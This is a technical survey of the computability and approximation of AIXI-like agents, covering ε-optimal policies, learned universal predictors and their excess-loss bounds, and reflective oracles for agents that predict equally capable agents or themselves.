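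ε/2 + ε/4 + ε/8 + … = ε.

The tolerances from step t onward add up to ε × 2^(-t+1), so the policy is ε-optimal after every history and gets closer to optimal as time passes. In the example with daily rewards, with ε = 0.01, the agent can choose 0.50 for the first six days, losing about 0.0006 in total. From the seventh day the tolerance is below 0.0001, so the agent must choose 0.51.

Leike and Hutter check only a single step in their published proof, but they note that the tolerance can shrink at any computable rate without making the policy harder to compute in the limit. Guesses may take longer to settle when the tolerance is smaller, but they still settle.

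### A mixture that hides the halting problem

A limit computable policy comes with no guarantee about how good its current guess is. Leike and Hutter show that for some universal machines, this can't be fixed even for a fairly large ε. They start with an ordinary universal mixture ξ and define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ until the observations spell out a number n as a run of 1s followed by a 0. The agent's next action then determines its future in ν:

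- **Action A** pays 1/2 at every later step.
- **Action B** pays 1 at every later step if program n halts. If program n never halts, the environment ends.

This environment is lower semicomputable. A program can assign probability 0 to every percept after B and raise it if program n halts.

The new prior is ν/2 + ξ/8. It is still universal, because it gives every string at least an eighth of the probability that ξ does. Until the agent makes this choice, ν and ξ assign the same probabilities, so no observation can change their relative weights. We don't know how ξ behaves after the choice, but all values lie between 0 and 1, so ξ can add at most 1/8 to the value of either action.

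| | Value of A | Value of B | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program n halts | 1/4 to 3/8 | 1/2 to 5/8 | B, by at least 1/8 |
| Program n never halts | 1/4 to 3/8 | 0 to 1/8 | A, by at least 1/8 |

(Scaling the weights so that they add up to 1 only makes these gaps larger.)

A policy that is ε-optimal for ε = 1/9 can't lose as much as 1/8. It must therefore choose B exactly when program n halts, which means it solves the halting problem. So no computable policy is even 1/9-optimal under this prior.

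A limit computable policy can converge to the optimal action by guessing A until program n halts and then switching to B. But if program n is still running after a billion steps, the current guess is either optimal or at least 1/8 short of optimal, and the agent has no general way to tell which.

An agent that has to act needs a rule for when to stop waiting. If that rule is computable, the whole policy is computable too, as with predictions from M. After some histories, such a policy is at least 1/9 below the optimum.

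The requirement to do well after every history is essential here. If policies are judged only from the first step, a computable policy can come arbitrarily close to optimal, because discounting makes rewards beyond some step m negligible and there are only finitely many histories before then. In principle, a programmer could list the best action for each of these histories in a table. But filling in the table may require knowing whether certain programs halt, and the table doesn't cover later steps.

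A similar construction gives an even harder problem under the iterative value. Action B gives reward 1 at each step, but the environment ends if program n stops printing digits. The iterative value ignores rewards received before an environment ends, so B has value 1 in ν if program n prints infinitely many digits and 0 otherwise. A 1/9-optimal policy would have to distinguish these cases, which even a limit computable policy can't do.

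### When the agent knows its environment

A program can compute an ε-optimal policy for any ε > 0 if the agent knows its environment, the environment is computable and certain to continue forever, and the discounts are computable.

The program chooses a horizon beyond which the remaining rewards are together worth less than ε/2, then works backwards from it. It takes the highest value among the available actions at each point where the agent acts, and averages the values of the possible percepts, weighted by probability, at each point where the environment responds. The program can bound the error in every step.

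For example, suppose each reward counts for 10% less than the one before, and ε is 0.1. Rewards after the first 29 steps are worth less than 0.05 in total, because 0.9^29 is about 0.047. With two actions and two percepts at each step, there are 4^29 histories of that length, or about 3 × 10^17. The policy is computable, but computing it this way would take a great deal of computation. The agent would also have to look ahead again from each new history and reduce its tolerance as before.

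In general, an exactly optimal policy is still only limit computable, because the environment could offer the pairs of bets from the previous section, and always choosing optimally between them would solve the halting problem.

### Being close to AIXI and acting well

An approximation to AIXI is only as good as AIXI, and a badly chosen universal machine can make AIXI behave poorly forever. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) describes a "dogmatic" prior that gives a large weight to an environment in which departing from some policy π earns zero reward forever. AIXI then follows π as long as it expects a reasonable reward from doing so.

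Suppose the task is to predict bits for a reward of 1 per correct bit, and π gets every third bit right. With a dogmatic prior for π, AIXI gets only a third of the bits right, while random guessing would get half. Changing the machine causes M to make only a limited number of extra mistakes, because M receives the next bit whatever it predicts. AIXI doesn't observe the results of actions it avoids, so it may never correct a false belief that they lead to low reward. Leike concludes that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of prior.

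This makes the 1/9 construction less worrying in one respect, because it also depends on a specially chosen machine. But it means that ε-optimality under ξ does not ensure good results in the true environment.

Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp adds exploration to AIXI. At each step t, it calculates how much it could expect to learn about its environment by exploring. If this exceeds a threshold ε_t, it explores for long enough to cover almost all of the discounted future. Otherwise, it takes one step as AIXI would. Under suitable discounting, BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, including random ones. This means the gap between its value and the best possible value, averaged over all steps so far, converges to 0.

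BayesExp uses exactly optimal policies, so ties are a problem for it too. Leike and Hutter don't know whether it is limit computable, but they expect it isn't. They therefore replace its policies with approximate ones, allowing a loss of ε_t/2 when exploring and 2^(-t) when seeking reward. The resulting agent is limit computable and still weakly asymptotically optimal, provided the thresholds ε_t shrink slowly enough that exploration takes up a vanishing share of the agent's time.

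Missing probability can also mislead an agent that explores. Leike and Hutter consider an agent that seeks unpredictable percepts and must choose between two actions. The first identifies the environment but produces a percept only 10% of the time. The second produces the same percept in every environment, but only 50% of the time. If the agent ignores the missing probability, it scores the first action at about 0.43 bits and the second at 0.5, so it chooses the action from which it learns nothing. If it first scales up the probabilities so that they sum to 1, the scores become 1 bit and 0 bits.

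Even when exploration works as intended, asymptotic optimality is a weak standard in environments with traps, where one mistake can permanently rule out good rewards. To be sure of finding the best rewards, an agent must try actions that might lead into a trap. Once it is trapped, every action may be equally bad and therefore optimal, so the agent can still count as asymptotically optimal.

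## Planning with a learned approximation

No program can compute AIXI's universal mixture, so a working agent must replace it with a model it can run. Researchers have tried mixtures of simpler hypotheses and neural networks trained to imitate the universal mixture. A good imitation predicts almost as well as the mixture on average, but it can predict very badly in a rare environment. An agent that plans with the imitation can also choose the actions whose results the imitation predicts worst.

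### Mixtures that an agent can run

AIXI is uncomputable partly because some candidate programs run forever and partly because there are infinitely many candidates. AIXItl, Hutter's computable version, limits both the running time and the length of each program. *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (Katayama, 2019) points out that this leaves finitely many programs, so if all rewards are fractions, the agent can calculate every action's value exactly and detect ties. But there are about 2^100 programs of 100 bits, so no real agent could try them all.

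Katayama replaces the time limit with a programming language in which every program finishes. To remove the length limit as well, Katayama sums over infinitely many programs using exact real arithmetic, which can calculate each action's value to as many digits as needed. Ties again prevent the agent from always making an exact choice, so Katayama adds random low-order digits to the programs' weights, which gives exact ties probability 0. By Putnam's argument, though, no language in which every program finishes can express every computable environment.

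In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) built an agent, MC-AIXI, that is practical enough to test. It replaces programs with context trees, which predict the next bit from the most recent ones. A tree might use only the last bit if that bit was 1, but the last three if it was 0. There are far too many trees to list, but a method called context tree weighting calculates the predictions of a mixture of all trees up to a chosen depth. The mixture gives simpler trees more weight, and the method's running time for each new bit is proportional to the depth.

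The mixture predicts well if some tree with a reasonable weight is a good model of the environment. If the environment depends on events further back than the trees cover, the errors may never fall to zero.

MC-AIXI plans by sampling possible futures from its model instead of listing them all. Veness and colleagues tested it on nine small problems, including mazes, noughts and crosses, a three-card version of poker and a version of Pacman with limited vision. In one problem, a tiger is behind one of two doors and gold is behind the other. The agent's reward is 10 for finding the gold, −100 for meeting the tiger and −1 for listening, which gives the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time. After listening once, opening the more promising door has an expected value of −6.5. If a second listen agrees with the first, the agent is about 97% sure and the value rises to about 6.7. The agent had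 to learn these odds from experience and look far enough ahead to see that listening is worthwhile.

On every problem except Pacman, MC-AIXI did at least as well as two earlier learning agents, U-Tree and Active-LZ. Veness and colleagues used Pacman, the largest problem, only to test how well MC-AIXI scaled. During learning, MC-AIXI sampled 500 futures per decision and looked only 2 to 12 steps ahead. An agent that looks so few steps ahead undervalues information that becomes useful later, so they also made MC-AIXI take random actions, very often at first and less often as it learned.

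### Training a network on random programs

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, trained neural networks to predict the output of randomly generated programs. Training reduced the networks' log loss, which is −log2 of the probability assigned to the actual next symbol, so a probability of 1/4 gives a loss of 2 bits. The predictor with the lowest average loss is the mixture that weights each program by its chance of being generated. Training therefore pushes a network towards this mixture without anyone having to calculate the mixture's predictions.

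To make the data computable, they stopped each program after 1,000 steps or 256 output symbols. They prove that the trained predictor would approach a normalised Solomonoff prior as these limits and the amount of data grew, if the network could represent the mixture and training found it. They call these assumptions unrealistic.

Larger networks predicted better. A separate experiment used data generated by random context trees, for which context tree weighting gives the best possible predictions. The largest Transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, matched those predictions on sequences of the length used in training. On sequences four times as long, the Transformers did poorly, while an LSTM, an older type of network, did better.

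For random programs, the best possible loss is unknown. All the networks beat a loose upper limit on it, calculated from the programs that produced the data, but this doesn't show how close they came to the best possible loss. Transformers trained on these programs also did slightly better on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, so some of what they had learned carried over.

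*Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) cites several later papers in this area, including a 2025 paper by Peter Bloem on training with random computations, a 2026 review by Genewein and colleagues, and work on the hypothesis that Transformers approximate Solomonoff induction. None of this work shows how close any deployed model is to a universal mixture.

### Excess loss

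The usual measure of that closeness is η, the excess log loss. To calculate it, we draw sequences from the mixture ξ, average the total log loss of the learned predictor over them, and subtract the average total log loss of ξ. For example, suppose ξ assigns probability 1/2 to each value of a single bit, while the learned predictor assigns 0.55 and 0.45. The average loss is about 1.007 bits for the learned predictor and 1 bit for ξ, so η is about 0.007 bits.

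η is a total for the whole sequence, so an η of 0.01 is strict. Over 256 symbols, it allows an average excess of only about 0.00004 bits per symbol.

An agent can estimate its own predictor's loss by testing it on new sequences. But η also depends on the loss of ξ, and if ξ is a universal mixture, that loss is an average over probabilities that no program can compute. Testing can also miss rare failures. If a predictor gives probability 0 to a sequence that has positive probability under ξ, η is infinite, even if that sequence never appears in the tests.

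### A good average and a rare environment

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, work out what a given η guarantees in a single environment. They take the difference between the predicted and true probability of each possible next symbol, square it, and add up the squares over all symbols and steps. If the environment has weight w in the mixture, the expected total is at most about

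1.1 × (log2(1/w) + η/w).

The first term is roughly what the exact mixture would also need to learn the environment. The second is the price of approximation. For η = 0.01, the two terms are:

| Weight w | log2(1/w) | η/w |
|---|---|---|
| 2^(-5) | 5 | 0.32 |
| 2^(-10) | 10 | 10.24 |
| 2^(-20) | 20 | about 10,500 |

The squared error at one step can't exceed 2, so the total over 1,000 steps is at most 2,000 for any predictor. For an environment of weight 2^(-20), the bound therefore guarantees nothing until the sequence is longer than about 5,760 steps. The exact mixture's total error would be at most about 14, however long the sequence. η would have to be about 0.00002 to bring the second term down to the size of the first.

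A better proof couldn't remove the second term. Suppose an environment of weight 2^(-20) always prints the same sequence, and ξ gives the first few hundred bits a probability of about 2^(-20). Let a predictor copy ξ everywhere except after those bits, where it gives each of the next 10,485 bits a probability of 1/2. Each changed prediction adds at most 1 bit to η, multiplied by the probability that a sequence drawn from ξ reaches it, which is at most about 2^(-20). All the changes together therefore add at most about 0.01 to η. But in this environment, the predictor makes every one of the changed predictions, and each adds 1/2 to the squared error, for a total of about 5,240.

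Li and Teng prove that a universal mixture contains infinitely many computable environments for which an error of this order is possible. They say they used AI tools to develop and draft all their proofs, then checked them. The construction above is simple enough to verify by hand.

The average error can be small even when the error in one environment is large. The extra error from using the learned predictor, averaged over all environments according to their weights, is at most 0.69η, or about 0.007 here. The environment in the example has an error of about 5,240 but a weight of less than one in a million, so it adds about 0.005 to the average. Vanessa Kosoy's optimal estimators had the same weakness, since they could be completely wrong about questions that rarely came up.

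If someone knows in advance which rare environments matter, they can include more of them in the training data. Suppose a tenth of the training sequences come from an important family of environments. Then the second term, averaged over that family, is at most about η/0.1, or 0.1, however rare the family was before. This assumes that training still reaches the same η on the new data. The term could also be much larger for a single member of the family than the average.

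Li and Teng also consider training on the square of a sequence's total log loss, which penalises large losses more heavily. The second term then becomes the square root of η/w, where η is now the excess in this loss. For η = 0.01 and w = 2^(-20), the term is about 102 instead of 10,500. However, the bound also gains a term that grows with the logarithm of the sequence's length.

### Plans that the training data seldom covered

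A planning agent's actions help determine which of its model's predictions it relies on, whereas a predictor has no influence on which sequence it sees. Suwandi studies an agent whose model learned from interactions in which a training policy chose the actions. In this setting, η measures the model's excess loss in predicting the environment's responses under that policy, so it does not limit the model's errors about actions the policy never took.

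Suppose the agent must choose a sequence of 20 actions, each either 0 or 1, and then receives a reward of either 1 or 0. The sequence of all 0s has a 1/4 chance of the reward, and every other sequence has a 1/2 chance. The model is right about the other sequences but gives the all-0s sequence a 3/4 chance. If the training policy chose actions at random, it would try this sequence about once in a million attempts, so η is less than one millionth. But the planner compares all the sequences and always chooses this one, which earns 1/4 less in expected reward than any other sequence would.

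This happens because a planner picks the plan with the highest predicted value, and a plan can rank highest because the model overestimates its value. The more plans the planner compares, the more chances for such an error. The errors can be largest for plans that were rare in training, where they affect η least.

Errors in the other direction can also persist. Suppose the training policy always took a safe action with a 1/2 chance of reward, although an alternative had a 9/10 chance. A model that gives the alternative a 1/10 chance has an η of 0. The planner keeps choosing the safe action, losing 0.4 in expected reward each time, and gets no data that would correct the model.

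Rare actions can make the problem of rare environments worse. If the agent always takes an action that the training policy took 1% of the time, the second term in the prediction bound can grow from η/w to 100η/w. Suwandi proves that this happens, up to a constant factor, for infinitely many computable environments in a universal mixture. The factor 1/w disappears if the agent's observations before its predictions don't distinguish the rare environment from the others, because the model then can't be wrong about the rare environment without being equally wrong about the common ones.

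### A bound on the value of a plan

Suwandi also bounds the error in a plan's predicted value. Suppose the total reward, or return, always lies between 0 and 1. A branch is a history together with the agent's next action. For a chosen number c, call a branch poorly covered if the plan reaches it more than c times as often as the training policy did. Let δ be the probability that the plan ever enters such a branch, with both frequencies calculated under ξ. The plan's value under the learned model then differs from its value under ξ by at most

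δ + √((ln 2/2) × c × η).

With η = 0.01, c = 4 and δ = 0.02, the square root is about 0.12 and the whole bound is about 0.14. c can be whichever value gives the best bound. Raising c to 9 could at best reduce δ to 0, but would increase the square root to about 0.18.

The proof uses a hybrid model that follows ξ until the agent enters a poorly covered branch and follows the learned model from then on. The hybrid differs from ξ only after the agent enters such a branch, so their expected returns differ by at most δ. Before entering one, the agent reaches each branch at most c times as often as the training policy did, so the learned model's excess loss is at most cη. By Pinsker's inequality, the expected returns under the hybrid and the learned model then differ by at most the square root above.

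An agent that picks the plan with the highest predicted value can lose up to twice the error in each value, as with the single choices discussed earlier. If the error is at most 0.14 for both the plan it picks and the best plan, it loses at most about 0.28. The best plan must also be well covered, because otherwise the agent might underestimate it and choose a worse one.

The bound needs the term δ even when η is 0. Suppose that with probability 0.02 a plan takes an action the training policy never tried, and otherwise takes a familiar action with reward 0. If the new action's reward is 1 but the model predicts 0, the model's estimate of the plan's value is off by 0.02, which equals δ.

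The square root is also necessary. Suppose a risky action has a 0.45 chance of reward, but the model gives it a 0.55 chance. If the training policy took this action a quarter of the time and the model is right about everything else, η is about 0.0072. With c = 4, no branch is poorly covered, and the bound is about 0.1002, while the actual error is 0.1. If the error were ten times smaller, η would be about a hundred times smaller, so for small η, no bound proportional to η could hold in such cases. If there is also a safe action with a 1/2 chance of reward, the planner still picks the risky one and loses 0.05 in expected reward.

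### What the bounds assume

These results are theorems about models that meet certain conditions, and nobody has shown that any deployed model meets them. The main condition is a known limit on η for the agent's interactions with its environment. Neither a low loss on the training data nor a good score on unrelated text establishes this limit. An agent also can't generally calculate δ, because δ depends on how often the plan would reach each branch under ξ. Even if both numbers were known, the bound would compare the learned model with ξ and not with the true environment, so it wouldn't correct for any fault in the prior.

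Limited memory can also make a small η impossible. Suppose the environment shows a random bit and later repeats it. A model that has forgotten the first bit can only guess the second, which adds 1 bit to η however long it trains. With η = 1 and c = 4, the square root alone is about 1.18, so the bound guarantees nothing, because returns lie between 0 and 1.

The results also apply only up to a fixed horizon. If ξ gives positive weight to every computable sequence, no single computable predictor can keep η bounded as the horizon grows. Suwandi proves this with a version of Putnam's construction, which produces a sequence on which the predictor never gives the next bit a probability above 5/8. If that sequence has weight w, then η over H steps is at least about 0.68wH − 1. For w = 2^(-20), this bound allows η to stay small for about the first 1.5 million steps, but then it rises above zero and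 keeps growing. The proof still allows an agent to use a different predictor for each horizon.

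## Predicting other agents that reason the same way

AIXI considers only lower semicomputable environments, but its own policy is uncomputable. An environment that contains a second AIXI is therefore generally not among its hypotheses, so two such agents are not guaranteed to learn to predict each other.

More computing power doesn't make it possible to predict an agent that reasons the same way, because the other agent gets that power too. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, point out that a machine that can look up whether any ordinary program halts can predict ordinary programs, but not in general other machines with the same ability.

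Matching pennies illustrates the problem of predicting an agent that reasons the same way. Two players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the choices match, and player 2 wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs and each has the other's code. If each simulates the other, player 1 simulates player 2 simulating player 1, and so on without end, so neither ever chooses. If they could predict each other perfectly by some other method, there would be a contradiction. If player 1 chose heads, player 2 would foresee this and choose tails, but player 1 would foresee that and choose tails instead.

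Game theory avoids the contradiction by letting players randomize. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. In matching pennies, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads with probability 1/2. But this doesn't explain how a player who starts out uncertain about the opponent would come to play it.

### The grain of truth problem

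In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that, under certain conditions, players who repeat a game forever eventually come close to playing an approximate Nash equilibrium. Each player must know their own payoffs, see every move, and always choose the best response to their beliefs. Each player's prior must also contain a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use.

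The difficulty is finding a large set of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that same set. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small set that works for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round of this game, a player earns more by defecting than by cooperating, but both players earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Each strategy in the set cooperates until a fixed round, or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. A player who expects the opponent to use one of these strategies does best by using one too.

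If we add tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, to the set, the best response may no longer be in it. Adding that best response changes the players' beliefs, which changes their best responses again. The set must somehow be large enough from the start to contain the players' best responses.

### An oracle for programs that use the oracle

In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that a program can query for answers it may be unable to compute. A reflective oracle takes a program T and a fraction q, and reports whether T outputs 1 with probability greater than q. T may toss coins, and it may query the same oracle. If T always outputs 0 or 1, the rule is:

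- If T outputs 1 with probability above q, the oracle returns "yes".
- If T outputs 1 with probability below q, the oracle returns "no".
- If the probability is exactly q, the oracle may choose its answer at random.

Suppose T asks the oracle whether T outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 after a "yes" and 1 after a "no". If the probability were above 1/2, the oracle would always return "yes", so T would never output 1. If it were below 1/2, the oracle would always return "no", so T would always output 1. So T must output 1 with probability exactly 1/2, which requires the oracle to return "yes" half the time. If T asked about 0.3 instead, it would have to output 1 with probability 0.3, which requires the oracle to return "yes" with probability 0.7.

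Some programs might run forever without any output. If T outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever, the oracle may treat the probability of a 1 as any fixed number from 0.3 to 0.5.

### Matching pennies with a shared oracle

An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions. Let U(heads) and U(tails) be their expected utilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent writes a program E that outputs 1 with probability

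(U(heads) − U(tails) + 1)/2.

The probability that E outputs 1 is above 1/2 exactly when heads is better. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2, and chooses heads if the answer is "yes". E can simulate the game once for each action and toss a coin whose bias depends on the two results, so it doesn't need to calculate the expected utilities. The simulation includes the other player, but it finishes because that player makes only one query.

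In matching pennies, let h1 and h2 be the players' probabilities of choosing heads. Player 1 wins with probability h2 by choosing heads and 1 − h2 by choosing tails, so player 1's program outputs 1 with probability h2. If h2 is above 1/2, player 1 always chooses heads and player 2 always chooses tails, so h2 is 0. If h2 is below 1/2, player 1 always chooses tails and player 2 always chooses heads, so h2 is 1. Both cases are contradictory, so h2 must be 1/2. By similar reasoning, h1 is also 1/2.

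Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium of the games they play comes from some reflective oracle. When a game has several equilibria, the oracle therefore determines which one they play. Suppose two drivers must each keep left or right, and crash unless they choose the same side. Even though the drivers reason the same way each time, one reflective oracle makes both keep left, another makes both keep right, and a third makes both choose at random, so that they crash half the time.

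### Why such an oracle exists

The existence proof starts with a candidate that assigns two kinds of number: a probability of "yes" to every query, and a probability of outputting 1 to every program. It then describes how to revise the candidate:

1. For a query about T and q, the new probability of "yes" is 1 if T's number is above q and 0 if it is below q. If T's number equals q, any value from 0 to 1 is allowed.
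2. A program's new number comes from following the program for one step. If it tosses a coin, for example, its new number is the average of the numbers for the two ways it could continue. If it queries the oracle, the candidate's probability of "yes" supplies the weights.

A candidate that is one of its own allowed revisions gives a reflective oracle.

For the program that does the opposite of the oracle's answer, revision changes any candidate below 1/2 to 1 and any candidate above 1/2 to 0. At exactly 1/2, revision allows every value from 0 to 1, so the candidate can stay at 1/2. If the oracle had to give a definite answer at equality, revision would change 1/2 to 0 or 1 as well, and no candidate would stay the same.

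Brouwer's theorem, which provided the prices for logical induction, applies only to continuous rules, and this rule jumps from 0 to 1 at q. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem allows such a jump if the rule permits every value between 0 and 1 at that point. Fallenstein and colleagues use a version of Kakutani's theorem that covers infinitely many queries. It shows that an oracle exists but doesn't give a way to find one.

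### Does an ideal need a convergent approximation?

In 2015, Abram Demski, who proposed the random-theory prior described earlier, used reflective oracles to illustrate a general worry about idealized agents. He thought an ideal taught little about real agents unless some approximation converged to it, however slowly, because something can be possible at one level of computability and impossible at another. He believed reflective oracles had no such approximation. If he was right, the ability to understand equally capable agents might be possible only for idealized agents that no real agent resembles.

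Benya Fallenstein replied that the important distinction is whether a program halts with the answer. A limit computable quantity requires running a program for some unknown length of time. One level higher, there are two unknown numbers, and how large the second must be depends on the first. Fallenstein thought this was a smaller step than losing the guarantee of an answer. No real agent would compute a reflective oracle. It was meant to model perfect reasoners that understand one another, in the hope of learning about imperfect ones. Fallenstein guessed that some variant of the oracle could be approximated, but thought this less likely for an AIXI-like agent built on it.

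A year later, Leike and colleagues, including Fallenstein, proved that some reflective oracle is limit computable, and that AIXI-like agents built on it are too. Reflective oracles therefore pass Demski's test, but they fail Fallenstein's. Suppose a program could approximate the oracle's probability of "yes" within 1/3 for any query. Then we could write a program T that approximates it for the query "does T output 1 with probability above 1/2?" and outputs 0 if the approximation is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. T involves no randomness, so the oracle must answer correctly, saying "yes" with probability 0 or 1. An approximation within 1/3 is on the same side of 1/2 as that probability, so T outputs 0 if the oracle says "yes" and 1 if it says "no". Either way the oracle's answer is wrong, so no such program can exist.

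Fallenstein's line seems more useful to an agent that has to act, since convergence alone doesn't limit how wrong the agent's current estimate is. But passing Demski's test does answer his specific worry, because it shows that mutual understanding doesn't require abilities that no convergent approximation can have.

### Finding the oracle by trial and error

Leike and colleagues find the oracle with a backtracking search. They number all the queries. At stage k, a candidate gives each of the first k queries a probability of "yes" that is a multiple of 2^(-k). The search tests the candidate by running the programs in these queries for k steps. It allows for the rounding in the candidate's probabilities and ignores unfinished runs, so it never overestimates how likely an output is. It rejects the candidate if a program already outputs 1 with probability above the query's threshold q and the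 candidate's answer isn't a certain "yes". It applies the corresponding test for "no".

If a candidate passes, the search extends it to stage k+1 by adding one query and adjusting each earlier value by at most 2^(-k-1). If no extension passes, the search goes back and tries another candidate.

For example, suppose that at stage 5 the search gives probability 1 to "yes" for the program that does the opposite. The program hasn't had time to finish, so the search detects no error. By stage 10 the program has finished, and it outputs 0 almost every time, which requires the answer "no". The adjustments since stage 5 total less than 1/32, so they can't bring the value down from 1 to 1/2, and the search has to backtrack. At stage 10, even 513/1024 fails the test, and only 1/2 passes.

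Each stage has finitely many candidates, and by the existence proof, some sequence of them can continue forever. The search therefore settles on one candidate for each stage. These candidates converge to a reflective oracle, because any violation would show up after finitely many steps. However, there is no signal when the search has revised a given stage for the last time.

This search finds one reflective oracle, but most are not limit computable. Infinitely many programs run forever without output, and an oracle may treat each of them as certain to output 1 or certain to output 0. This gives uncountably many oracles, but only countably many programs could approximate them.

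A reflective oracle is also weaker than one that solves the halting problem. Suppose a program runs another program, p, and outputs 1 if p halts. The oracle must report that the first program outputs 1 with probability above 1/2 if p halts, but it may report the same thing if p runs forever. Leike and colleagues prove that no single program can decide halting with every reflective oracle, whatever queries it makes.

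### Learning to play against an equal

For a fixed reflective oracle, the set of policies that programs with access to it can follow includes all computable policies. It also includes best responses to beliefs about the set, which solves the grain of truth problem. A Bayesian mixture of the policies is in the set because the oracle fills in the probability lost to programs that never finish, and the best responses are in it because the oracle handles ties.

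If the oracle is limit computable, these optimal policies are too. By contrast, the known method for following AIXI's exactly optimal policy needs correct answers about halting. Ties between actions cause less trouble here because a program only has to approximate the probability of choosing each action, rather than settle on one.

Leike and colleagues said in 2016 that convergence to equilibrium in known repeated games followed immediately from Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, concede that the 2016 paper did not formulate this result fully correctly or prove it. They supply the missing mixture of strategies and the proof, and extend reflective oracles to more than two possible outputs. They also drop the 2016 paper's requirement that each player know the others are Bayesian.

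Their result has to avoid an earlier impossibility theorem. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed that adding small random real numbers to the payoffs in games like matching pennies makes rational players almost surely fail to learn to predict each other. A rational player randomizes only when two actions are exactly tied, and random payoffs almost never produce exact ties. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their players consider only countably many possible games, which excludes arbitrary real payoffs. The oracle can also fill in missing probabilities so that the two actions tie exactly. This reply is correct, but it makes the equilibrium depend on ties that a small change in the payoffs could destroy.

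Players who don't know the game may never reach equilibrium. Leike and colleagues give an example in which player 1 repeats heads, heads, tails, while player 2 always chooses heads. Player 2 wins a third of the time but could win every round by repeating tails, tails, heads. If both have dogmatic priors of the kind that can trap AIXI, neither ever changes its routine. Both correctly predict what they see, so neither discovers that it could do better.

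Thompson sampling avoids this by making players explore. A player draws one environment at random according to their current beliefs, follows the best policy for it long enough to cover most of the discounted future, and then draws again. If every player does this in a computable game, the probability that a given player is within ε of their best response converges to 1 for any ε > 0. Some limit computable policies achieve this. The proof needs prior weights that add up to 1 and have an error bound, so it doesn't cover Solomonoff's weights. It also doesn't show how well the players would respond to situations that don't arise.

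All these results assume that the players use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for people, though they think it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for an agent predicting itself. Approximating the oracle doesn't remove the assumption. If the two drivers run the same search but stop at different times, one might stop at a candidate that makes both keep left, and the other after the search has backtracked to a candidate that makes both keep right. They would then crash, even though each has a convergent approximation to the same oracle.

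### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to an agent that is part of the world it predicts. AIXI predicts only its percepts and treats its actions as free choices made from outside the world. An embedded agent instead considers hypotheses about the whole universe. Each hypothesis is a single program that produces both the agent's actions and its percepts, so the agent's own actions can be evidence about the rest of the world.

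This can change its choices. Suppose two copies of an agent play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with these rewards:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 0.6 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 1 | 0.2 |

An agent that treats the other's choice as independent of its own defects, because defecting has a higher reward in either column. If an embedded agent instead thinks there is a 0.9 probability that the other will make the same choice as it does, cooperating has an expected reward of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 and defecting has 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28, so it cooperates. Meulemans and colleagues show that a universal prior favours beliefs of this kind, because a universe whose agents share code has a shorter description. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent should treat its own choice as evidence about the other's, and the oracle doesn't settle that question.

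The embedded agent needs a universal prior over universes that may contain agents using that same prior. Meulemans and colleagues show that reflective oracles can provide such a prior. They also propose an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, whose oracle directly answers questions about the prior.

| | Reflective oracle | Oracle for the reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does this program output 1 with probability above q? | Does the prior give this next bit a probability above q? |
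| Probability lost to programs that never finish | Goes to 0 or 1 arbitrarily | Left out of the prediction |
| Agents' priors | Can differ | Must be the same |
| Queries | Unlimited | Limited in advance for each output bit |
| Planning | Exact, over an infinite future | Approximate, over finitely many steps |

An agent that can query the inductor's oracle can bound the error in its estimates, which a limit computable belief doesn't allow. Ten queries, each halving the range of possible values, find the probability of the next bit to within 1/1024. If the probability equals the midpoint of the range, the oracle answers randomly, but either half still contains the probability because the midpoint is an endpoint of both.

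Meulemans and colleagues prove that if agents using the inductor extend their planning horizon and reduce their tolerance over time, they eventually choose nearly best responses to their own beliefs, and those beliefs predict what they observe. This is weaker than a Nash equilibrium, because an agent can still be wrong about the effects of actions it never takes. If the planning horizon is fixed, agents are not guaranteed to choose even nearly best responses to their beliefs.

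Leaving out the lost probability makes the inductor closer to Solomonoff's prior than a reflective oracle is, but also makes the oracle harder to approximate. The backtracking search works because its estimates of output probabilities only rise, so any violation it finds is permanent. Like M's predictions, the inductor's are ratios of two rising quantities, so they can fall again after exceeding q. A search therefore can't permanently reject a candidate because a prediction has exceeded q, and the proof that some reflective oracle is limit computable doesn't apply directly.
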